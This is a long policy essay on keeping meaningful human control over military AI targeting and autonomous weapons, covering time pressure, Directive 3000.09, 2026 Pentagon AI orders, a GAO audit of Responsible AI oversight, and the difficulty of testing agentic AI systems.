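The argument for command assumes that the officer who signs an order was able to judge it. The Cove, an Australian Army professional forum, tested this assumption in 2026 with a scenario in which a partner country's software recommends a target with a confidence score of 0.94. The partner's analysts have spent 16 hours on the file. The Australian commander has never met them and has 90 seconds to authorise the strike, and the legal officer has 30 seconds to advise.

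The commander asks whether they are working to the partner's standard or Australia's, because published Australian doctrine does not yet set a standard for this situation. The strike goes well, and the commander thinks about it for the next six months. Even if the score is well calibrated, about six in every hundred such recommendations would be wrong, and the commander could not tell from the score which ones.

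Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) explain in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* why a human signature may not be enough to ensure real control of an attack. Campaigners against autonomous weapons use "meaningful human control" to distinguish such control from perfunctory approval. The paper extends the idea to decision-support systems, requiring that people be able to check the software's reported detections, form an informed view of its advice, foresee the likely effects of following that advice, and reject it. A person without these abilities provides only "a procedural façade of control."

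In some cases, time is short whatever the military does. A nuclear missile usually takes less than 30 minutes to reach its target. A program that detected launches faster could leave leaders less time to think, because a false alarm could start a nuclear war and officers would have to check each warning. If the program saved three minutes and the check took five, leaders would have two minutes less than before. Officers would need to check even if the program had a high average accuracy, because nobody can predict which warning will be false.

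In other cases, superiors create the time pressure. Amoroso and colleagues cite an anonymous source who said that the Israeli army's targeting division judged its staff during the war in Gaza by how many targets they produced. The paper relies on Yuval Abraham's reporting, so it does not independently confirm this account. It also presents Lavender's reported 10 per cent error rate as an established fact, which is too confident. The evidence for automation bias in general is stronger, because researchers have also found it in experiments on aviation and other work under time pressure.

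Personal accountability can even make the problem worse. Agreeing with the software is safer for an officer's career, because an officer who wrongly overrules it will probably take the blame alone, while one who accepts bad advice can partly blame the software. Legal responsibility may not correct this, since the law of war judges commanders by the information reasonably available to them at the time. A rushed officer who acted on a high score from the software could have a good defence, and it might be hard to hold anyone else responsible.

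The person who approves an attack may also lose control of what the weapon attacks, as with the tank column that scattered into a wood. In a similar example from Tan, a drone swarm breaks the law of war while hunting for scattered tanks, and it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target is responsible.

The American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, may be a real case of staff having too little time to check targets. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) summarises allegations that an AI algorithm identified the target, that the data was out of date, and that the people who were supposed to catch the error missed it. *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing*, by the campaign group Drone Wars UK, quotes a Bloomberg investigation which found that staff reassessed and approved more than a thousand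 potential targets in days, when similar work in earlier wars had taken weeks or months. The case is better evidence about rushed checking than about the software, because an old database could also have misled staff who used no AI.

### What orders and training can repair

A defender of command can reply that these are failures of command, which better orders would fix. Generals can remove any time pressure that generals create. For example, headquarters could stop judging analysts by the number of targets they approve, cap how many targets the software proposes each day, or limit its proposals to vehicles and weapons.

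Amoroso and colleagues recommend that engineers design software to slow people down at high-stakes decisions and warn them when they seem to be relying on it too heavily. They also recommend that militaries define who is responsible for what, from the design of a system to its use, and train officers to doubt the software as well as operate it, since some people accept its advice only when it confirms what they already believed. For autonomous weapons, the International Committee of the Red Cross also wants limits on how long, how widely and on what scale forces use them. Amoroso and colleagues would prefer a treaty on all this, but their second choice is to put the principles into national doctrine and military manuals.

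The Cove suggests five procedures that a unit could write for itself:

- The operator reads out the recommendation, its confidence score, the model and the source of the data, and the commander acknowledges each one aloud.
- Staff flag any recommendation that rests on data of unknown origin, comes from a partner or follows a recent software update.
- A second officer must approve strikes above a set level of risk.
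- The legal officer asks five set questions, including whether the unit can identify the target as lawful without the AI.
- The unit keeps a record of each AI-assisted strike and reviews it afterwards.

A commanding officer could introduce most of these procedures within days, which supports the argument for command. But each takes time to carry out. If the legal officer in the scenario had to ask all five questions in 30 seconds, there would be six seconds for each question and answer. The Cove suggests a shortened version of the first procedure for urgent strikes and reminds its readers that they can refuse.

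The reply is therefore convincing where superiors have created the hurry, but only if they want to slow down, because their subordinates cannot cancel the quotas they set. It is much weaker where the enemy sets the pace, as with an incoming missile, because orders cannot give the defenders more time. In those cases, a military can exercise judgement only by doing some of the thinking beforehand.

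### The case for settling limits beforehand

In peacetime, officials have time to consult lawyers, test systems and train crews. The Cove reports an officer's remark that the doctrine cycle is slower than the enemy's and the training cycle is slower still. If a military agrees on its procedures only after a war begins, the first crews will have to improvise. In October 2023 Israel's high command took less than seven hours to widen its officers' authority, which left very little time to design a check on how they used that authority.

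Officials may also be more impartial in peacetime. A minister who writes a rule on autonomous drones before a war does not know whether the drones will help the country's own forces more than enemy drones will harm its civilians. Once the war starts, the minister knows which permissions would help that week, and the people harmed by a mistake may be foreigners whom the minister has no duty to represent.

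Militaries already plan to delegate some decisions to machines. POST, the British Parliament's science and technology office, notes that automatic air-defence systems have been in service for over 20 years, and cites an estimate that 89 countries use them. Britain's systems include Phalanx, a gun that can fire at incoming missiles faster than a human operator could. A crew with seconds to react cannot consider each missile, so the navy has to decide beforehand what the gun may fire at and when the crew may switch it on. Setting rules beforehand works well for a narrow class of targets close to the ship, but it is a poor model for a drone looking for military vehicles in a town, where the wrong targets are much more common and look more like the right ones.

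Advance rules can also allow exceptions that expire. NSPM-11 has an example, though it concerns suppliers rather than weapons. It directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, but lets agency heads grant exceptions of up to one year. They must report each exception in writing to two of the president's advisers within 30 days, and cannot leave this to a deputy. The memorandum does not address whether they may renew an exception.

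Governments that have time to agree on rules may still fail to do so. Their long talks on autonomous weapons at the United Nations have not produced a treaty. A strict ban on changing the rules in wartime would also have blocked General McKiernan's directive after the Azizabad air strike in Afghanistan. Advance rules would work better as a minimum. Commanders could tighten them at any time, as they usually can with rules of engagement, but loosen them only in ways the rules already allowed.

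### Rules that misjudge the technology

Critics of advance rules can point to Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon wrote the first version in 2012 and the current one in 2023, before AI agents could do much staff work. Two American proposals from 2026 try to fix the resulting gaps.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, argues that officials still look for autonomy in the drone or missile, although the software that directs many drones may soon choose the targets. Bondar and Mande would define an autonomous weapon system as any agent that can select and engage targets once activated, whether it runs inside a munition or in the software that commands one. A program that assigned targets to a hundred simple drones would count, even if no single drone chose a target.

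The new definition is less clear about software that only advises. According to the paper, the directive would cover any agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which could include a program like Lavender. But the formal definition requires the agent to act without further human intervention, and an officer approved Lavender's targets, however briefly. A military could therefore keep such a program outside the definition by having someone nominally approve its targets.

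Tan would keep the directive's existing categories and clarify them. He wants the Pentagon to explain how tightly an operator must define a "specific target group", so that an officer would know whether approval for one tank formation still covers its tanks after they scatter. He also wants it to settle where AI agents fit in those categories. He puts more weight than CSIS on how a force chooses to use a weapon. Anduril's Altius drone, for instance, can reportedly complete a mission by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still decides whether to attack. The drone might meet a definition based on what it can do but not one based on how the force has authorised it to operate.

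Experts also use these terms loosely. CSIS says that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, but later in the same paper it says that Russia is fielding fully autonomous systems. A peacetime rule that depends on such a term could be outdated or ambiguous by the first day of a war. Limits on time, area and type of target should remain usable for longer, since they apply whether the decision comes from a drone, a server or an agent.

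Britain has the opposite problem, because its rule is flexible enough to allow almost any change. Its 2022 policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. In late May 2026 Al Carns, the armed forces minister, said there must always be a human in the loop, but that Britain must be able to remove that human "when required" because its adversaries would not care about having one. The Financial Times article *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval* reports that some officials wanted human involvement to be optional. Carns insisted that his position was consistent with current policy. If he was right, the policy did little to settle when a human must be involved.

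The Financial Times described a debate rather than a decision, and senior figures disagreed in public. City AM's *UK defence chief* reports that the head of the armed forces, Rich Knighton, said Britain would not let AI decide independently to kill. Britain also told the United Nations in 2024 that it did not intend to develop fully autonomous weapons. However, it defined such weapons as those without context-appropriate human involvement, so the promise leaves as much room for interpretation as the policy does. The government had begun a wider review of its rules for uncrewed and autonomous systems in February 2026.

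Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026) records that over the summer Britain got a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, and its third defence secretary of the year, Wes Streeting. Cole and Wilkinson report that in August Burnham signed an agreement that lets Britain train its military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data. The agreement partly answers the objection that peacetime officials know too little, because Britain can learn from a current war without writing its rules during one. However, Ukrainian data may be a poor guide to a war at sea or against a different enemy.

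### A waiver that lapses after 60 days

In the invented example from earlier, a unit wants its drones to search for tanks after jamming cuts the radio link. On 1 March the deputy secretary of defense waives the senior review that Directive 3000.09 normally requires. The waiver limits the drones to one area and one model of tank, and it lapses on 30 April unless the deputy secretary renews it. If it lapses, the unit must restore the old setting, which makes a drone turn back when it loses its link.

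Someone who thinks command is enough could accept the waiver but would probably dislike its expiry date. The commander can already suspend the search mode after a bad strike. If the waiver expired during an enemy offensive, the weapon could also become unavailable regardless of how well it works. On this view, the waiver should last until a responsible officer finds a reason to end it.

Supporters of advance rules would like the expiry date because the safeguard returns by default if everyone is too busy to review the waiver, and whoever wants to keep the exception has to get it renewed. The commander dislikes it for the same reason. But supporters would want officials to set the waiver's terms before the war, including its maximum length, the evidence required for renewal and any absolute limits, such as a ban on attacking people. Otherwise the hurried officials who grant the waiver would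 also decide how hard it should be to renew.

Amoroso and colleagues' test applies to renewing the waiver as well as to the strike. In a two-year war, the deputy secretary would have to renew the waiver twelve times. If each file arrived on the waiver's last afternoon with a recommendation to approve, the signature would soon become a formality. To make a real decision, the deputy secretary would need a record of what the drones attacked and enough time to read it.

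Sixty days may not produce much evidence. Suppose the drones make 100 attacks after losing their links, and checkers find that every target was a tank of the right model. If the true error rate were 3 per cent, a clean record would still occur about one time in twenty. To rule out an error rate of 1 per cent with the same confidence, the unit would need about 300 clean attacks. Someone would also have to check each attack, which is difficult when the drone has no link and has destroyed itself.

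The software may also change during those 60 days. With weekly updates, the unit would receive eight new versions before the waiver lapsed, so much of the evidence would concern code that it no longer used. People who doubt peacetime rules would expect officials to make this kind of mistake when they set the number of days in advance. Officials could reduce the problem by making the waiver lapse after 60 days or after any major change to the target-recognition software, whichever came first. They could also suspend it automatically after the first confirmed attack on a civilian vehicle, instead of waiting until 30 April.

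## How long the American rule changes have taken

A decade passed between the first and second editions of Directive 3000.09. American officials have moved faster since the start of 2026, issuing a series of orders on AI and drones that mostly set deadlines in days. Officials rarely disclose when they first recognised a need for change, so some intervals in the table start from an order to act and others only from the previous edition.

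| Change | Trigger | Date issued | Interval | Layer | Direction | At war? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09, first edition | Need for a policy on autonomous weapons | 21 November 2012 | Start unknown | Directive | Tighter | Yes, in Afghanistan |
| Directive 3000.09, reissue | Reissue requirement, advances in AI | 25 January 2023 | 10 years 2 months after first edition | Directive | Slightly tighter | No major war |
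| AI strategy memorandum | Race with rival powers | 9 January 2026 | Start unknown | Secretary's memo | Looser | Before the Iran war |
| Joint targeting doctrine | "Multi-year process" | April 2026 | About 19 months after last edition | Doctrine | Mixed | Iran war had begun |
| NSPM-11 | Wish to speed up adoption of AI | 5 June 2026 | Start unknown | Presidential memo | Mostly looser | Iran war had begun |
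| Agent Network | AI strategy memorandum | 25 June 2026 | 167 days after the memo | New system, not a rule | Wider use of AI | Iran war had begun |
| Directive 3000.09, next edition | NSPM-11 | Due 3 September 2026; no public report of a text | 90 days allowed | Directive | Unknown | Unknown |
| Counter-drone memorandum | Drone flights over US bases, slow approvals | 28 September 2026; corrected 5 November | 38 days to the correction | Acquisition and testing | Mostly looser | "Peacetime", according to Hegseth |
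| Autonomous Warfare Command | Drone warfare, especially in Ukraine | Announced 30 September 2026 | 366 days planned to first capability | Organisation | Neither | "Peacetime", according to Hegseth |

The last column is the least certain. In January Hegseth told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war", which suggests that the country was not at war then. In September, after the United States had gone to war with Iran, he called the new command the fastest peacetime change to the military in modern history, according to Voice of America's Ukrainian service.

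### Directive 3000.09 and the 90-day deadline

The Federation of American Scientists reported at the time that the Pentagon wrote the first edition of the directive to reduce the chance that a failure in an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon would cause an unintended attack. When the Pentagon reissued the directive in 2023, it cited changes in the world and its own requirements to "reissue and update directives within certain time periods." The announcement does not specify those periods, though the gap between editions would fit a ten-year limit.

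Horowitz told reporters that the new edition was "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense (2023). The text grew from 15 pages to 24. According to a later Breaking Defense article, the additions include ethical principles, a full-page flowchart of the decisions officials must work through, and the working group that prepares files for senior review, but no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

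Most of the ten years passed before anyone started the rewriting. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that Horowitz received the task in 2022, so he and his colleagues finished it in about a year at most. Similarly, the US Navy set up its single anti-submarine command quickly in 1943 once King had decided on it. The yearly reviews in NSPM-11 could therefore save a lot of time, although officials can review a text without changing it.

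Trump's 90-day deadline for the next edition of the directive fell on 3 September 2026. In late July, Tan still described the update as pending, and no public report of a new text had appeared by early December, about 180 days after the order. The Pentagon may still have met the deadline without announcing the new text, as it never announced the April targeting doctrine, which is unclassified.

The defence committees in Congress should know of any change, because the 30-day notice must describe and explain it, according to the Congressional Research Service. If Hegseth signed a new edition on the last permitted day, the notice was due by 3 October. A lack of press reports is weak evidence either way, because a notice to a committee isn't a public announcement.

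The contents of a new edition are also hard to predict. The White House asked for a text that respects the chain of command and is consistent with its wider AI policy. That policy calls for both rigorous testing and the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", so a drafter could use it to justify a looser or a stricter directive.

Relying on an official summary instead of the text would also be risky. A Pentagon official told NOTUS in June that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities," but the 2023 edition does not require a human in the loop.

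Gallego objected to the "compressed" deadline itself. He warned in his letter that an accident with a weapon could lead another country to close its bases or airspace to American forces, and that an enemy might deliberately cause such an accident by manipulating a system the Pentagon had fielded in haste. Ninety days is short compared with the 2023 rewrite. But the drafters of the next edition had a recent text to work from, and three months may have been enough if they only needed to clarify a few definitions.

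The other deadlines in NSPM-11 made the job harder. Trump also made Hegseth responsible, usually with other officials, for six tasks due within 120 days, by 3 October, including a joint strategy for managing AI risks and standard methods for testing national-security AI. The Pentagon therefore had to finish its weapons policy a month before the testing methods were due, even though the policy might depend on them. Some of the same specialists probably worked on several of these documents at once.

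Trump rescinded National Security Memorandum-25, a Biden-era document on AI, and its associated guidance on the day he signed the new memorandum. Officials then had up to 90 days to issue a detailed policy for governing AI in national security systems. Existing law and Directive 3000.09 still applied during that time, but the schedule allowed a gap of up to three months between the old guidance and its replacement. This gives some support to the view that governments remove oversight faster than they build it.

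### A doctrine nineteen months after the last one

The September 2024 and April 2026 editions of the doctrine came out nineteen months apart, but the Joint Staff's "multi-year process" suggests that the later edition took longer than that to produce. If the process took at least two years, staff began work on the later edition before the earlier one came out.

The April edition has a new chapter on the future of targeting. NDTV reports that, according to the chapter, the speed of war and enemies' progress may require American forces "to adopt completely autonomous systems." The edition also tells the military not to rely too much on AI output without human oversight. It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions made with AI, but does not provide them.

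A spokesperson called the revisions "significant" and named the AI chapter and the material on reducing civilian harm as key updates. It is therefore hard to say whether the edition loosens or tightens the rules. A forecast does not authorise commanders to use autonomous weapons, though it may encourage the people who plan and buy weapons to prepare for them. Outsiders also can't compare the new edition with the last one line by line, because the most recent public version dates from 2018.

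### From a January order to a network of agents

The January memorandum moved faster because it needed only the secretary's signature. The Department of War (2026) used it to tell senior leaders to accept that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", which in AI usually means that a system does not behave quite as people want. Hegseth gave each service chief and combatant commander 30 days to name an official in charge of integrating AI. Anyone who refused a data request from the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer had seven days to justify the refusal. Acquisition officials had 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" wording into contracts for AI services, a demand relevant to the dispute with Anthropic.

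Hegseth also listed testing and certification among the areas where officials should remove "blockers." He created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive "non-statutory requirements." Directive 3000.09 is not a statute, so on a literal reading the board could waive parts of it. But the directive reserves waivers of its senior review for the deputy secretary, and the memorandum does not specify which document would prevail. Congress might not be notified of a waiver from the board, because the 2026 law requires notice of waivers issued under the directive, and Pentagon lawyers might argue that the board's waiver was not one of them. No public account describes the board waiving any part of the directive.

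The memorandum named seven "pace-setting projects" and required a first demonstration of each within six months. One was Agent Network, a set of AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution." The Pentagon launched it on 25 June, two weeks before the deadline. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reports that the agents will analyse operational data and recommend courses of action, and that early uses include "predictive targeting." The launch date is a good guide to how fast the Pentagon could start a project, but not to when the agents became useful to a commander.

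Cameron Stanley, the chief digital and AI officer, said the network would keep human judgement at the centre of every targeting decision. According to MeriTalk, the Pentagon also described the humans' roles as supervisory. Supervision could mean approving every target or stepping in only when something looks wrong, which would give humans much less control. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) notes continuing concerns about how the military will govern such agents. The Pentagon launched the network ten weeks before the deadline for a new Directive 3000.09, in which officials could have settled whether the directive covers agents that handle targets.

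### Ten days for lawyers, 30 for everyone else

The counter-drone memorandum is the best recent example of a secretary using deadlines to change a slow approval process. It covers equipment for detecting and stopping drones, and only some of that equipment uses AI. According to the Department of War's *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland*, Hegseth had already replaced about ten older memoranda with a single policy on 8 December 2025. That policy gave commanders at American bases more discretion to act against drones. Less than ten months later, he turned to the paperwork commanders needed before they could use the equipment.

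If an office does not answer a request within 30 days, the requester must notify the secretary's front office, ExecutiveGov reports. Silence does not count as approval, but the rule gives officials a reason to answer before the secretary's staff ask about the delay. Each approval step must also have a named owner, a deadline and a way to appeal to higher levels. Vincent (2026) adds in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* that reviewers must treat delay as an operational risk. Another instruction is meant to cut the time for approving tested software and network connections from months to days or weeks.

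The ten-day limit on legal reviews starts only when the supplier provides test data. A review could still take months if the supplier is slow or the lawyers keep asking for more data. The limit would be hardest to meet for a system with new target-recognition software, because the system's lawfulness might depend on how often it confuses a drone with something else. A passive sensor raises fewer legal questions, and the memorandum exempts equipment that isn't a weapon from extensive review.

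Hegseth issued the corrected memorandum 38 days after the original. The first version sent completed legal reviews through a deputy general counsel who was supposed to coordinate legal support for the Pentagon's drone programmes. The corrected version removes that official and sends the reviews through the counter-drone task force's own legal adviser, according to Vincent. The Pentagon has not publicly explained the change. The memorandum was meant to speed up lawyers' work, but until the correction it directed them to an official the Pentagon either never intended or no longer wanted to use. Hegseth could fix this by signing a new copy, whereas Congress would probably need months to fix a similar mistake in a statute.

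The Pentagon has also tightened a rule quickly. Its August 2026 instruction on software development took effect eight days after approval and requires programmers to treat AI-generated code as unverified. MeriTalk reports that they must also keep a record of the models, versions and significant datasets they use. That record could help an investigator trace a faulty targeting update to the tool that wrote it. The instruction may have been able to start so soon because much of the work it adds falls on teams that already review code.

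### A new command in a year

Hegseth's plan for a drone headquarters grew during 2026. On 29 April he told a House committee that the Pentagon would "shortly announce a sub-unified command of autonomous warfare", meaning a headquarters under an existing combatant command. The legal blog Inside Government Contracts reports that the department was then asking Congress for about $54 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which had received about $226 million before.

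Hegseth announced a larger organization, the Autonomous Warfare Command, 154 days later. *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026) describes it as the military's twelfth combatant command. In October Hegseth said that each service would also set up a component command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*). A team called Project Agincourt, led by the former Marine and Goldman Sachs trader Owen West, is planning the command and reports directly to Hegseth.

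Vincent obtained the team's one-page memo of 30 November, which sets these dates:

| Date | Planned step |
|---|---|
| 4 December 2026 | Send guidance to the joint force and direct the services to create career fields for robotics |
| 31 December 2026 | Confer with Congress on buying powers and other "service-like" authorities |
| 7 January 2027 | Send the president a nominee for commander |
| 1 October 2027 | Reach initial operational capability, the point at which the command can do its basic work |

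If Rosen is right about promotion, the career fields may matter more than their place on the list suggests, because a robotics specialist cannot easily advance in a service that has no robotics speciality. But reports of the memo don't mention a career field for testing or auditing autonomous systems, so the people who find faults in those systems may not benefit.

Ukraine set up its Unmanned Systems Forces faster. Their first commander took up the post 125 days after Zelensky's decree, while the American plan allows 99 days just to choose a nominee, whom the Senate would then have to confirm. Ukraine was fighting an invasion and could build on units that had used drones in combat for two years. A year would still be quick for an American command that takes people, money and authority from several services. If Congress had not given the headquarters everything the planners wanted, they could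 still open it on time by having Hegseth delegate powers he already has, as a fallback.

### Rules and the turnover of AI models

Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, told NOTUS that officials can write an AI policy and "find six months later it's outdated." An estimate for 2026 from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the technology, suggests that a new AI model becomes the best available about every seven weeks. At that rate, the best model would change almost twice during the 90 days allowed for a new Directive 3000.09, about seven times while the Pentagon sets up its drone command, and about twelve times in the nineteen months between targeting doctrines.

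This comparison exaggerates the problem for general rules, such as limits on time and area. Horowitz told NOTUS that his team had drafted the 2023 directive to be adaptable to new technology, and most of its conditions do not refer to a particular kind of software. A rule that changed every seven weeks would also be useless to a soldier who had to learn it.

A change at the top of a ranking of AI models doesn't measure danger. The new leader may be only slightly better at mathematics or programming. A commander changes the risk much more by letting an old model send targets straight to a missile battery. Drones often run small recognition programs on their onboard computers, and these have their own update schedules. The seven-week rate is for 2026, so applying it to the decade before the 2023 directive would be misleading.

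The comparison is more useful for testing and approval. In his January memorandum, Hegseth wanted the latest models in service within 30 days of their public release. If each model led for seven weeks and the Pentagon met that target exactly, troops would have the leading model for only the last 19 days of its lead. A three-month test would end after two newer models had overtaken the one being tested. The Pentagon could then choose between an older model it understood fairly well and a newer one it had barely examined.

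For weapons, the directive favors the older model, because changed software must be tested again. Rounds is probably right about test methods and lists of approved models, which have to keep up with the software. His case is weaker on the directive's basic requirements.

### What did the war with Iran change?

The dates give only modest support to the idea that the war with Iran explains the hurry in 2026. Hegseth signed the AI strategy memorandum before the war, and staff had probably registered it before the new year, since its file numbers end in 25. The memorandum also ordered Agent Network, whose partners at launch were the Pacific, Southern and European commands, according to the Department of War. Central Command, which covers Iran, was not among them.

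The targeting doctrine is the most plausible case of a wartime lesson entering a rule. The Pentagon approved it weeks after announcing an investigation into the strike on the school in Minab, and it contains new material on civilian harm. The Joint Staff's explanation still makes sense for most of the text, because officers could hardly have written and agreed on a whole edition in those few weeks, though they could have added a few paragraphs. Checking this would require a draft from before the war, and the Pentagon has released neither a draft nor the finished edition. Bloomberg said in a report carried by NDTV that it was not clear whether the document reflected lessons from Iran.

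NSPM-11 is closer in time to the war, since Trump signed it after American forces had used AI in the fighting. Its opening section blames earlier administrations for excessive bureaucracy and dependence on single suppliers, and does not mention Iran. The supplier problem may still connect it to the war indirectly, because Anthropic's models were in use for Iran operations when the company and the Pentagon fell out. For the new command, Hegseth cited Ukraine, arguing that its lesson was to build as adaptable a system as possible rather than rely on one type of drone.

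The clearest claim of rapid change in the war zone is about practice, not rules. Stanley (2026) told a House committee in May 2026 that the time needed to "synchronize targeting" in Central Command's area had fallen "from weeks to hours." He attributed this to a fourfold increase in users and an eightfold increase in daily AI data use. He gave no dates for the improvement, so some of it may have come before the war, and he was describing his own department's success. According to NOTUS, Anthropic's Claude reportedly helped organise 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the war.

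If these accounts are even roughly right, American targeting became much faster while the published rules on autonomous weapons stayed the same.

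## Whether a new rule changes what units do

Units can also carry on as before after the rules change. Suppose the secretary of defense orders a monthly check on a random sample of the targets that each AI program proposes. Somebody has to fund the checkers' posts, recruit people with security clearances and train them to recognise mistaken targets. The supplier has to add a way to export the program's results, and commanders have to hand over their strike records. Until then, the rule is in force but nobody follows it, and an inspector who looked only for the signed order would wrongly record full compliance.

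### The audit of October 2026

The best evidence on this comes from *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026 by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. It examines "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's name for its approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy. The Pentagon adopted ethical principles for AI in February 2020, and a deputy secretary's memo of May 2021 set out six tenets for applying them. A 2022 plan divided the work into 64 lines of effort, such as developing tools and processes for each stage of a system's life. The chief digital and AI officer's staff write the guidance, and the services and defence agencies carry out most of it.

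Military Times reported that 29 of the 64 efforts were still incomplete by April 2026, so the Pentagon had finished 55 per cent of them in roughly four years. One of the first efforts was for each service and agency to name or hire someone to lead the work, which is probably easier than most of what remains. Some of the unfinished efforts may no longer fit the policy. GAO notes that Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 reinterpreted Responsible AI to mean using models without supplier restrictions on lawful military use.

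The division that runs the programme has very few people. The Pentagon authorised ten posts for it in 2023, including one for an AI ethicist, and had filled three by February 2026. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a restructuring. The department reported 378 uses of AI that February. The services are responsible for most day-to-day oversight, but they are supposed to get their guidance from the division.

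The restructuring began in August 2025, when the Pentagon moved the AI office from the deputy secretary's direct supervision to the under secretary for research and engineering. MeriTalk's *DoD Moves CDAO Under Research, Engineering Arm* reports that an official promised the move would add no layers of review. It also describes a wave of departures among the office's leaders and technical staff earlier that year. Andrew Mapes, a senior official in the office, says in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the move has helped it work faster. He may well be right despite the vacancies, because he was talking about delivering AI to users, and the vacancies were in the division that tells users how to employ it safely. Rogelberg (2026), in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*, reports that use rose nearly nineteenfold by the department's own count,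 though adoption was still below 50 per cent.

The Pentagon also has a Responsible AI Working Council, where the services and agencies are supposed to settle common problems. It did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said the division's staff had been too busy to organise meetings because they were writing guidance on generative AI and contributing to a government-wide project on AI risk.

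Officials from four components, the Pentagon's term for its services and agencies, said that during the gap they had run into problems the council might have helped with. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post that quotes the audit at length, gives two examples. The Joint Staff had trouble coordinating its part of the 2022 plan, and the Air Force struggled to get examples of good practice from others while setting up its own oversight. The council has met again since August 2025 but still has no charter that sets its duties or how often it should meet.

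### Ten projects and what officials knew about them

GAO also surveyed ten components, including the Army, Navy, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command, and asked each about one AI project. The projects included automatic target recognition and software agents. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that the survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025 and that nine of the ten had set up oversight bodies in their guidance, or begun to. Seven had taken steps towards actual oversight activities. The difference is small, but it would be expected if setting up an oversight body is easier than carrying out oversight.

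Officials' answers about the projects themselves were less reassuring. Four said none of their project's requirements matched the Responsible AI tenets. Builders design a system to meet its requirements, so a tenet that never becomes a requirement may have no effect on the design. Three officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output after deployment, while seven said someone would.

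Six officials said their offices had identified risks in using the system in operations, and four said theirs had not. The offices that identified risks are not necessarily more worrying than the others, because a team has to look for risks to find any. The other four may have had harmless systems or early-stage projects, or they may not have looked hard enough.

Ten projects cannot show how common these problems are, as GAO cautions. Even if it had drawn the ten at random, three "don't know" answers would be compatible with a true share from about 7 to 65 per cent. GAO also relied on officials' reports about their own work. But these officials were close to the projects, and if they did not know about the plans for monitoring, an operator in the field was unlikely to know more.

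The survey is limited as evidence about wartime because officials answered it before Hegseth's January 2026 strategy and before the war with Iran. It shows how a 2021 memo had fared after four years, mostly in peacetime. The memo was also not a binding instruction, and a stricter document might have done better. But a binding rule would have needed much the same staff, tools and training. According to Bot Mutiny, the Marine Corps told GAO that Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems. Making the memo compulsory would not have made those tools available.

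GAO recommended that the AI office write a charter for the council and deal with its staffing needs. The Pentagon agreed to both by email. A GAO representative confirmed to NPR, in an article carried by KJZZ, that the Pentagon had done neither by 22 October. The Pentagon did not answer when NPR asked for a date. Eight days is far too short for hiring, but it might have been enough to draft a charter for a council that already exists.

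The Pentagon's earlier record is a better guide to whether it will act on such an agreement. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (December 2023) found that the Pentagon could not fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce. GAO recommended setting a timeline for doing so, and that recommendation was still outstanding in May 2026, 29 months later. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports that GAO has now asked Congress to consider ordering the Pentagon to act on it. The DoD Office of Inspector General also found that the directive and instruction meant to define the AI office's role were still drafts in June 2024, about two years after the office became fully operational. As a result, it reported, other parts of the department did not clearly know what the office was responsible for.

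### Agents that choose their own steps

Even if the Pentagon filled every post, its testers would still lack good methods for some of the newest systems. They can, however, test a program that finds tanks in photographs by showing it several thousand labelled photographs and counting its mistakes. They can then expect a similar error rate on similar photographs, because the sample represents them.

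A software agent is harder to sample. A staff officer might ask one for ways to reopen a supply road, and the agent might search intelligence reports, consult a map, ask a second agent to estimate fuel needs and draft options. If it could choose among five actions at each of ten steps, it could take about 9.8 million different routes to an answer, and a thousand test runs would cover at most about one in ten thousand of them. Many routes are nearly identical or absurd, so testers don't need to try them all, but they need some reason to believe that the routes they tried resemble the ones the agent will take in the field.

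Small errors also build up over a series of steps. If its errors were independent, an agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time would complete ten steps without a mistake about 90 per cent of the time, and fifty steps about 61 per cent. Errors usually aren't independent, because each step uses the result of the one before. If the agent puts a bridge in the wrong place at the second step, everything after it may be wrong and still look consistent to the officer who reads the plan.

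*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough public treatment of this problem. It reviews 240 documented testing practices and finds that the established methods rest on eight assumptions about the system under test, all of which agents weaken.

| What established tests assume | How an agent weakens the assumption |
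|---|---|
| Testers can set bounds on its behaviour | It chooses its own way to reach a goal |
| Testers can specify its inputs | It decides which sources to search |
| Its connections to other systems are fixed | It can pick up new tools or helper agents after certification |
| It behaves much the same way each time | The same request can produce a different chain of steps |
| Test results stay current | Its memory grows even if nobody updates the software |
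| Its objective stays the same | The pressure of an operation may shift what it pursues |
| Sound parts make a sound whole | Two agents can each give a valid answer and still contradict each other |
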